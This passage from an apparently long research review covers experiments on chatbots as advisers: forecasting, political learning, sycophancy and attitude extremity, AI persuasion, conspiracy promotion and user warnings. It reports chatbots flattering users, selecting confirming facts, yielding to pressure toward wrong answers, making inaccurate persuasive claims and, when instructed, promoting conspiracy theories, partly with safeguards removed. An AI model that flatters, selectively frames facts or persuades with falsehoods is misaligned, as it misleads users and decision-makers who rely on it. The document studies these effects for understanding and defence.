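| AI alone, average of the four models | | 0.055 |
| The prediction market | | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned back and forth did slightly better than the best models alone, which scored 0.046, and almost as well as the market. Those who used the AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering "50 per cent" to every question. Ming thinks they used it to support their first idea instead of challenging it. If so, sycophancy would be expected to have the same effect on a minister who asks a chatbot for a second opinion.

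Across all 42 people with AI, however, the average score works out at about 0.136, hardly better than the 0.147 of people without it. The differences between styles of using AI are suggestive at most. Ming classified people afterwards, so the successful ones may have been better forecasters anyway, and they did score higher on reasoning ability, curiosity and intellectual humility. Teammates also discussed the questions together, so the nine people's results are not independent. Oddly, those who supposedly copied the AI scored 0.104, worse than the 0.071 of the weakest of the four models. They must have departed from its answers more than copying would imply, or asked for them differently.

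Ming also tested a questioner, a small model that withheld answers and prompted people to reason. Nine of its 30 users reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of the 42 people who had ordinary assistants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who would probably have copied an answer scored 0.149, the same as people without AI. Users strongly disliked the questioner.

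AI forecasters are now much better than the assistants in these experiments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating their scores. In a tournament that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran from January to April 2026, professional forecasters still beat the bots. Few ministers forecast as well as either the professionals or the bots. On short-term, well-defined questions, a minister with access to one of these systems should probably depart from its forecast only for a specific reason, such as a confidential report that the system has not seen.

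### Learning political facts

Voters who use a chatbot would mostly have looked things up anyway, so it is more useful to compare the chatbot with a search engine. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election. They estimate that up to 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote.

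They then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. On the topics they had researched, people came to believe true statements more and false ones less. The estimated effect of research was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and the difference between chatbots and search engines was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, two minutes less than search engine users.

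In a further trial, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. This seems to conflict with Batista and Griffiths' rule-discovery experiment, in which a chatbot that chose confirming examples left people confident and wrong. The difference may be due to the tasks. Participants in the British trial were checking published claims about which the chatbot had plenty of information, and even a flattering model may tend not to endorse a plain falsehood. In the rule-discovery task, the chatbot misled people by selecting true examples that confirmed what they already believed.

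American experiments have found that people learn from chatbots. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that people who used ChatGPT to read about crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help and about as much as people who used Google. In the weeks around the November 2024 vote on ballot measures, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a chatbot built on California's official voter guide with the guide itself. The chatbot's users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than the guide's readers. This chatbot had vetted material to draw on, which a general-purpose chatbot may not have.

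These trials measured people's knowledge of established facts. They did not test whether people could weigh those facts against each other. Luettgau and colleagues' sessions were also short and used chatbots that mostly could not search the web.

### After the advice stops

An adviser can improve the decision at hand and still leave people worse prepared for the next one. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a test of this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them titled masters. Chess suits such a test because computers play far better than people and can score every move. In some games, the software named the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as critical but left the player to find the move. In the rest, players had no help.

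Telling players which move to make helped them more at the critical moment than only warning them that it was critical, but on their next moves they made more mistakes, took longer and struggled to find their rhythm. One admitted to having become lazy and trusting the signals "without calculating". Players who had only received the warning played better afterwards than those who had been told the move. Overall, both kinds of help were better than none. Experts benefited more than 70 per cent as much from the warning as from being told the move, while weaker players often needed the move.

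Laziness is only part of the explanation. A player who accepts a move from a computer ends up in a position they did not plan and may not understand, which the researchers call "uncharted waters". Something similar could happen to a minister who takes a chatbot's advice on an opening offer to a neighbouring state. The offer may be excellent, but when the other side responds with an unexpected demand, the minister has to continue the strategy without knowing why it began with that offer.

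The experiment followed players only to the end of a game, so we can't know from it whether months of advice would weaken or improve their skill. The warning also gave players more information than it seems to, because the software marked a moment as critical by calculating the best move and how much a mistake would hurt the player's position. An AI adviser can't do that calculation for a gas negotiation, so its warnings would sometimes come at the wrong moment or not at all.

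## Whether private conversations with chatbots make views more extreme

No computer can score a minister's view on whether households or factories should bear gas rationing. On such questions, researchers ask whether a private conversation with a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already leaned. Formal models of sycophancy and research on like-minded groups suggest that it could. Yet in short experiments, ordinary chatbots have not reliably made people more extreme, and in the broadest experiment they brought opposing sides closer together. Chatbots that researchers told to flatter have made some political views slightly more extreme.

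### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested in *DeliberationBench* whether talking to a chatbot changes people's views the way a deliberative poll does. They used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including America in One Room and the 2021 climate poll. Half of the twelve topics came from the most recent poll, a forum run with Meta on how chatbots should behave.

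They then recruited 4,088 Americans online, surveyed each on one topic and randomly assigned them to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic with the chatbot. The rest, the control group, chatted with it about travel. In the policy discussions, the models were told only to keep their name and maker secret. A suggested opening message asked the chatbot to be a "discussion partner" while the user explored their own views. These discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and afterwards 44 per cent of participants thought the chatbot had changed their mind about something.

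Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the chats. This correlation was significant for both the questions about US policy and those about chatbots, but it was absent among people who had talked about travel. It therefore came from discussing the issues, not from repeating the survey or simply using a chatbot.

Hewitt and colleagues use the polls as a standard because people who disagree about taxes can still agree that balanced materials and mixed groups are a fair way to change minds. They treat a match with the polls as a first sign that a chatbot's influence is legitimate. They concede that a chatbot might produce the same shifts by different means, or might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. A match between averages also says little about individuals, and on the spread of views the chats and the polls went in opposite directions:

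| Change, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of all views | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The changes in spread are small. On the scale from 0 to 1 that Luskin and colleagues use, a rise in spread of 0.11 is a homogenization score of −0.011, while the average across their 21 polls was 0.013. The rise was not significantly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.07; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time). However, the control group had only about 85 people per topic, so this comparison could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

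The figures for the two parties come from an analysis that Hewitt and colleagues had not planned in advance. The partisan gap hardly changed, so the figures are better evidence that the chats lacked a benefit of the polls than that the chats did harm.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation, since a chatbot may contradict its user less than a member of the opposing party would, but they did not test this. The polls also lasted much longer than ten minutes, and all their participants read the same briefing, whereas each chatbot user hears a different selection of arguments.

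All six models changed participants' views to a similar extent, even though participants found GPT-5 less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others. How much people like a chatbot therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

### Thirty decisions with a flattering adviser

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied choices instead of political opinions. About 1,500 American adults each completed ten tasks from a set of 30 that economists had assembled for an earlier project. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. Most of the tasks involved real money, and some had a correct answer.

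In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision alone, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one that had an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The chats lasted about three minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. They call the difference polarization, but "the gap between leanings" is clearer because the difference isn't about political parties.

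| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Extra-flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that favoured the user's leaning | | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between leanings, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks. Yet people who had leaned towards a higher number chose a lower one than they would have alone, and people who had leaned low chose a higher one. This narrowed the gap between the two groups' answers by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. On questions with correct answers, the chatbot also reduced users' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. With the extra-flattering chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

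The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was statistically significant in only ten. It widened noticeably in just one, where people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks and a lenient significance threshold, about one such result is expected by chance.

Most researchers did not predict these findings. Before revealing the outcome, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science. Most correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3 per cent expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would bring people closer together and that sycophancy would work against this. The experts were predicting a slightly different measure, which treated three either-or tasks differently, and on that measure the gap narrowed by only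 0.13. Their predictions counter the objection that Conlon and Schwardmann picked tasks in which nobody would have expected harm.

Three other explanations fit the results poorly. If people had noticed the flattery and reacted against it, the gap should have narrowed more with the extra-flattering chatbot, but it narrowed less. If the chats had only given people more time to think, what the chatbot wrote should not have mattered. If the chats had only made choices more random, accuracy should not have improved.

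### How one-sided advice can moderate a view

The most likely explanation is that the chatbot's arguments were lopsided, but less so than the ones people already had in mind. Suppose a minister who leans towards rationing can think of four arguments for it and one against, so 80 per cent of the minister's arguments favour it. A chatbot then lists five arguments for rationing and three against, including all those the minister already knew. The list still favours rationing, but the share of the minister's arguments that support it has fallen to 63 per cent. If the minister gives each argument equal weight, the minister's support for rationing should fall.

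A more flattering chatbot might list seven arguments for rationing and two against, again including those the minister knew. The share in favour would then be 78 per cent, almost the same as before the chat, so the minister's view should hardly move. The like-minded ministers became more extreme because pooling their private arguments for rationing left them with ten in favour and one against, or 91 per cent.

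The example is invented, but the experiment supports its reasoning. In tasks where a larger share of the chatbot's arguments favoured the user's side, the gap between leanings narrowed less. This share was the best predictor of the effect, followed by how warmly the chatbot agreed and then flattery. People who had misunderstood a task at first, and so probably had more to learn, moved further towards the other side than those who had not (0.36 against 0.19 standard deviations), although this difference could be due to chance.

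The same reasoning implies that a chatbot poses a greater risk to a well-briefed minister. A minister who already knows five arguments on each side, then hears five new ones for their leaning and three against it, ends up with ten arguments for it and eight against. The ordinary chatbot is more one-sided than this minister's own thinking, so it pushes them towards their original leaning. Experts may therefore need a more balanced adviser than the public does.

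### Chatbots told to validate political views

Political convictions are a harder test because people have usually held them for years. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect.

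In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their perspective, some with a version told to question it, and some with a version given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

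*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, and that the disagreeable one reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The increase in extremity is about as large as the outward movement in the free discussions of Swedish in Finland. Contrary to what Rathje and colleagues had predicted, the chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

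Their third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy that usually occur together, validating the user and selecting facts that support the user's view. Some chatbots gave facts when they agreed or disagreed with the user, and others gave none. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the agreeing version ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeing one. Without facts, there was no such difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. The selection of facts therefore seems to shift attitudes more than validation does, as the results of Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest. Removing only the validation would make a chatbot less pleasant but leave most of its influence in place.

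### How far the findings conflict

Three experiments measured different effects of chatbots, so their findings can all be true of the same conversations. One appeared to find that chatbots made people's views more varied, another that they made choices more similar, and a third that they made attitudes more extreme.

Suppose six ministers rate their support for rationing from 0 to 10. Three start at 3 and three at 7. Each then talks to a chatbot. The three who started at 3 end at 1, 3 and 8, and the three who started at 7 end at 2, 7 and 9. In each group, one minister has switched sides, one has not moved and one has moved further in the direction they already leaned.

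| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two camps' averages | 4 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of all six ratings | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Average distance from the midpoint | 2 | 3 |

The gap between leanings has halved, while the spread and the average extremity have each risen by about half. A researcher would conclude that the chatbot had brought people together if they reported only the gap, and that it had driven them apart if they reported only the spread or the extremity.

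Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether something like this happened in the experiment. They could sort participants by their first answer and see whether supporters and opponents of a proposal moved closer together. They would need to compare the result with the control group's to allow for regression to the mean.

The experiments also differ in what they compared the chatbot with and whether they told it to flatter:

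| | Subject | Compared with | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to flatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | Policy proposals | Chat about travel | Spread rose slightly; not significant against control | Not tested |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic and social decisions | No chat | Gap between leanings narrowed | No significant change in the gap |
| Rathje and colleagues | Guns, abortion, immigration, healthcare | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity | Extremity rose |

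None of the three experiments found that ordinary chatbots significantly increased the extremity or spread of views compared with getting no advice on the subject. The results disagree mainly about chatbots told to flatter, which made attitudes more extreme on guns and abortion but did not widen the gap in decisions about money and fairness.

The chatbots' instructions may explain part of this. The extra-flattering chatbot in the decision tasks still gave roughly one argument against the user's leaning for every three in favour, and a chatbot told to validate a user's view on abortion may have given fewer. The subject may also matter. Few participants had strong feelings about how much to save for a second growing season in a farming game, so they had more to learn and less reason to defend their initial view. An experiment that used the same chatbots and measures for both kinds of question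 could separate these explanations.

### When more confidence is justified

In the decision tasks, people became both less extreme and more certain. These changes can reasonably happen together, because a minister who moves halfway towards the view of an independent and equally accurate adviser makes smaller errors on average, and so has good reason to be more confident.

The results also depend on the wording of the question. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how certain they were that the best decision was close to the one they had chosen. Someone who sent $1.50 to a stranger could be very sure that the right amount was between $1.40 and $1.60, so a high rating could reflect certainty about a moderate choice. When participants instead rated how likely it was that the best decision was on the side they first leaned towards, the ordinary chatbot did not move the two groups further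 apart.

Extra confidence is justified if people have learned something that makes them right more often. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants became 0.14 standard deviations more certain on questions with correct answers, and their errors shrank by 0.12. These figures are in different units, so comparing them cannot establish whether participants were well calibrated.

The extra-flattering chatbot is a clearer cause for concern, because it raised certainty more than the ordinary one did and appears to have reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. Some of the added confidence probably came from reassurance rather than information. In Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery experiment, people likewise grew more confident when a chatbot gave them examples that fit the rule they had guessed, even if that rule was wrong.

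Conlon and Schwardmann interpret a 0.12 standard deviation increase in certainty on questions without a correct answer as a sign that the ordinary chatbot improved decisions. This goes too far, because flattery also makes people more certain. The increase shows that participants found the chats convincing, as they would have if the chats had misled them.

Talking to any chatbot may make people somewhat more confident in their views. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, an ordinary one, and two told to flatter, one mildly and one strongly. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between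 versions. But confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 per cent of those with the ordinary one. The study had no group without a chatbot, so part of the average rise could have come from spending a few minutes thinking about the question.

Neither Hewitt and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann measured fanaticism, because neither team showed participants new evidence against their view after the chat.

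### Whether users want to be flattered

Even if today's chatbots are fairly harmless, companies might make them more flattering if users rewarded it. People tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that challenges them. Rathje and colleagues found this consistently for political topics. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels and in random order. Of these people, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

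People did not like chatbots more when they were made more flattering than ordinary chatbots already are. Participants in the decision tasks rated the extra-flattering chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference was only marginally significant. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the ordinary and flattering versions in how respectful, trustworthy or satisfying people found them, but the objective version scored lower than the ordinary one on all three.

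These results fit together if ordinary chatbots already flatter users about as much as people like. Companies would then have little reason to increase or reduce the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance had not grown significantly since 2024.

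Trying to keep users happy can make a chatbot much less accurate. Naveed and Fain also gave their four versions a set of factual questions and had a simulated user repeatedly press for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 per cent and the most flattering one 8.7 per cent. A minister who argues with an ordinary chatbot may therefore persuade it to accept a wrong answer.

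It may be possible to keep a chatbot's warmth while removing its uncritical agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate chatbots in conversations they had read. Ratings of enthusiasm were associated with favourable opinions of the chatbot, and ratings of excessive eagerness to please were associated with unfavourable opinions. The results for uncritical agreement were mixed. But Naveed and Fain's objective version differed from the others in both its tone and how often it disagreed, so their experiment can't show which of these users disliked.

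Users are also poor judges of which chatbot is biased. Participants in the political experiments thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. An ideal reasoner can discount flattery it recognises, but these users mistook it for neutrality. A minister's impression that an AI adviser is fair is therefore weak evidence that it is.

### What brief, paid chats leave out

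Participants in these experiments talked for a few minutes about a subject the researchers had chosen. Conlon and Schwardmann offered a bonus for engaged, on-topic conversation, and Hewitt and colleagues suggested that users open by inviting the chatbot to help them explore their views. A minister who asks only for the case for rationing uses a chatbot quite differently. The decision experiment gives some reassurance about who uses chatbots and for what. People did not ask for AI help especially often on tasks where it pushed their leanings further apart, and those who used AI at least weekly moved further towards the other side than those who used it less.

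Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters such as relationships and careers with it every other day for three weeks. Their certainty in their own perspective stayed level or declined slightly over that time, and it was no higher with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The sycophantic AI also did not make people rate themselves more favourably against the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found such an effect after a single conversation.

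The sycophantic AI did change how people felt about other advisers. Compared with users of the neutral AI, its users became more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their conversations with other people. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed their problem enough. If ministers react the same way, a flattering chatbot could do harm without changing their views, because they might no longer take the question to a colleague who would have objected.

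The AI in the three-week trial kept no memory between conversations, whereas many commercial systems do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that all 14 models it tested more often agreed inappropriately with users when given a profile matched to the user. Earlier conversation that revealed something about the user had a similar effect. The profile had less effect when it was surrounded by a long conversation. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models and found that the effect of personal information on a model's independence could depend on the model's role.

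These tests of models do not show what happens to the people who use them. *Tailored to you* (2026) examines the effects of personalised chatbots over time. In one condition, the chatbot receives a summary of past conversations and an instruction to adapt to the user without directly mentioning the summary. A minister using such a chatbot might mistake its agreement for an independent opinion, when that opinion came partly from the minister's own earlier conversations with it.

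Beliefs tied to a person's identity are the other large gap. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may be more harmful where people's identity or self-image is at stake. Hewitt and colleagues covered taxes, voting rules and energy but left out immigration because the facts had changed too much since the polls. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people's own quarrels, where self-image matters a great deal. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship than an interaction with an AI that did not flatter them. The experiments do not show whether participants would have done better with no AI. A minister who has publicly defended a policy for years may be more like someone in a quarrel than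 someone deciding what to pay for coffee.

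## Experiments with AI instructed to persuade

A flattering chatbot pushes each minister towards the view that minister already holds, so its effects partly cancel in a divided cabinet, whereas a chatbot instructed to promote a policy pushes every minister the same way. Suppose seven of fifteen ministers support gas rationing and eight oppose it, and their support is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If flattery raises the supporters' scores by five points and lowers the opponents' by five, the cabinet's average hardly changes. But if the chatbot's operator has added a hidden sentence telling it to argue for rationing, and this raises every minister's score by five points, the cabinet may vote for rationing instead of against it.

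### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes to a model that researchers had told to persuade them of a set position, and rated the statement again. Their ratings moved an average of 9.4 points further towards that position than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much various changes to the model added to this effect.

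| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

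Tailoring arguments to each person made little difference to how well AI persuaded, though many people fear it. Training a model further or changing its instructions did much more, and neither requires a large company's resources. The software that picks among drafts raised the effect of one small open model from about six points to nine, at least equal to the older GPT-4o's effect.

The instruction to give facts worked because models persuaded people mainly by making many specific claims, but it also made those claims less accurate. With this instruction, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.5. In such conversations the AI made about 22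 checkable claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of about six claims and 16 per cent across all conditions. A minister who checked three of the 22 claims at random would find no inaccuracies about a third of the time.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the search for more material. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

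### Chatbots against expert debaters

Human lobbyists and campaigners also try to persuade ministers and voters, so it matters whether AI does it better. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In written conversations, they moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

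The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much material it can supply, and might be smaller in a spoken conversation.

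Participants could not tell when this material was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also left participants feeling they had learned a lot, just as accurate ones did.

The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A temporary shift is still enough for someone who wants to influence a cabinet vote tomorrow or an election next week.

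### Conspiracy theories, for and against

AI can also correct false beliefs by supplying specific evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Researchers have since tried similar conversations to reduce doubts about climate science and vaccines.

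*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method works equally well in reverse. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments false. The table shows how belief changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

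| Chatbot | Argued against the theory | Argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

On average, the chatbots were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Participants in the first experiment also thought that the chatbots arguing for and against the theory were about equally unbiased.

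Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds without significantly weakening the case against them. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it after it began presenting accurate facts. In the rest, it still raised belief in the theory by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot also misled its users when it could report only true facts.

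GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had such an instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A user's protection therefore depended heavily on which company built the chatbot.

Some results favoured the truth even without these safeguards. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. People were also much less willing to post a newly acquired conspiracy belief on social media than to post a correction. After a second conversation, in which participants learned that the chatbot had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted, their belief fell to about six points below where it had started. That correction came immediately and covered every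 false claim, but people misled outside an experiment may never receive one.

### Chatbots that argue for the middle

Conspiracy theories are mostly false, so lowering belief in them is usually an improvement. Improvement is harder to define for policy questions. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) took the midpoint of its opinion scale as the goal. In the first experiment, 811 Americans rated how much the United States should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). Walter excluded people who chose 4 (keep the current level). GPT-4o then spent up to six minutes trying to persuade some of the others to choose 4.

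Of these people, 32.8 per cent moved closer to the middle, compared with 9.1 per cent of a control group. Walter describes the effect as a 20-percentage-point reduction in polarization, based on an estimate that participants ended 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control group, where the greatest possible distance is 3. The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed by 15 per cent. Walter still detected an effect about a month later, in a follow-up survey disguised as an unrelated study.

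Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to validate participants' opinions and strengthen their confidence. These instructions could have exaggerated the difference between the groups, but probably not by much, since only 6.7 per cent of the control group moved away from the middle.

Walter's instructions also show how a chatbot can use facts selectively to moderate people's views. It could tell opponents of aid that American aid was only about 0.35 per cent of the country's annual output, and tell people who wanted more aid that the United States had already provided about $175 billion. Walter had both arguments fact-checked, but each group received the figure that suited the chatbot's goal. If the evidence supported much more aid, or none, this chatbot would have moved half of its users away from the better answer.

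In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a $1 bonus for changing their partner's mind, and with a written list of arguments. All three moved people towards the middle by similar amounts, with no significant differences between them. Every group received arguments, and Walter again left out people who started at the midpoint, so some of the movement could be random error.

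This tie seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' findings that AI persuades better than debaters and that conversations persuade 41 to 52 per cent better than a short written message. The results probably differ because Walter gave the chatbot, the human persuaders and the readers the same list of ten arguments. The chatbot could therefore make little use of its main advantage, finding more arguments. The AI and the debaters also tied once the researchers limited how much the AI could write.

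### Two ways of disagreeing

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested whether it matters if a chatbot presents the same counterarguments bluntly or politely. In two experiments, 1,035 Americans gave their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy. GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme view. One version was firm and direct. Another acknowledged the user's points, hedged its own and ended each message as an attentive listener would, for example with a question. A control group talked about firefighters.

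Both versions made people's views less extreme, by just over a quarter of a standard deviation across the two experiments, and the versions' effects did not differ significantly. Only the receptive version made people feel warmer towards humans who disagreed with them. Its users were also more willing to talk to such a person than the blunt version's users were, and more inclined to admit that their own views might be wrong. The arguments seem to have changed people's positions, while the AI's manner affected how open they were to hearing more.

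Greater openness would work against fanaticism, but Hruschka and Appel measured openness only by asking people about themselves immediately after the chat. They did not test how people responded to new evidence.

Other chatbots have improved relations between parties without trying to change anyone's policy views. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had people talk briefly to a chatbot that represented the opposing party, and the conversation corrected some of their misperceptions about that party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people became less hostile after talking to a chatbot whose opinions did not fit their expectations of a party. But people may prefer other conversations, so few might choose such an adviser.

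### Whether warnings also block the truth

If users cannot tell which claims are false, they might still protect themselves by trusting persuasive chatbots less. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning before a political conversation with a chatbot. The warning was that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it cut the chatbot's effect by 48 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 37 to 60 per cent. Adding which side the chatbot would take to the warning made no significant difference.

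The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. This is encouraging, but it does not show that people who were warned would still accept an accurate correction. Orchinik and Rand tested only contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and left the effect on factual beliefs to future research.

An experiment on economic misconceptions gives more reason to worry. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a belief that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus and stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning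 also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

| | No message | Strongest message about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| People who fully reversed their view | 34.4% | 22.1% |

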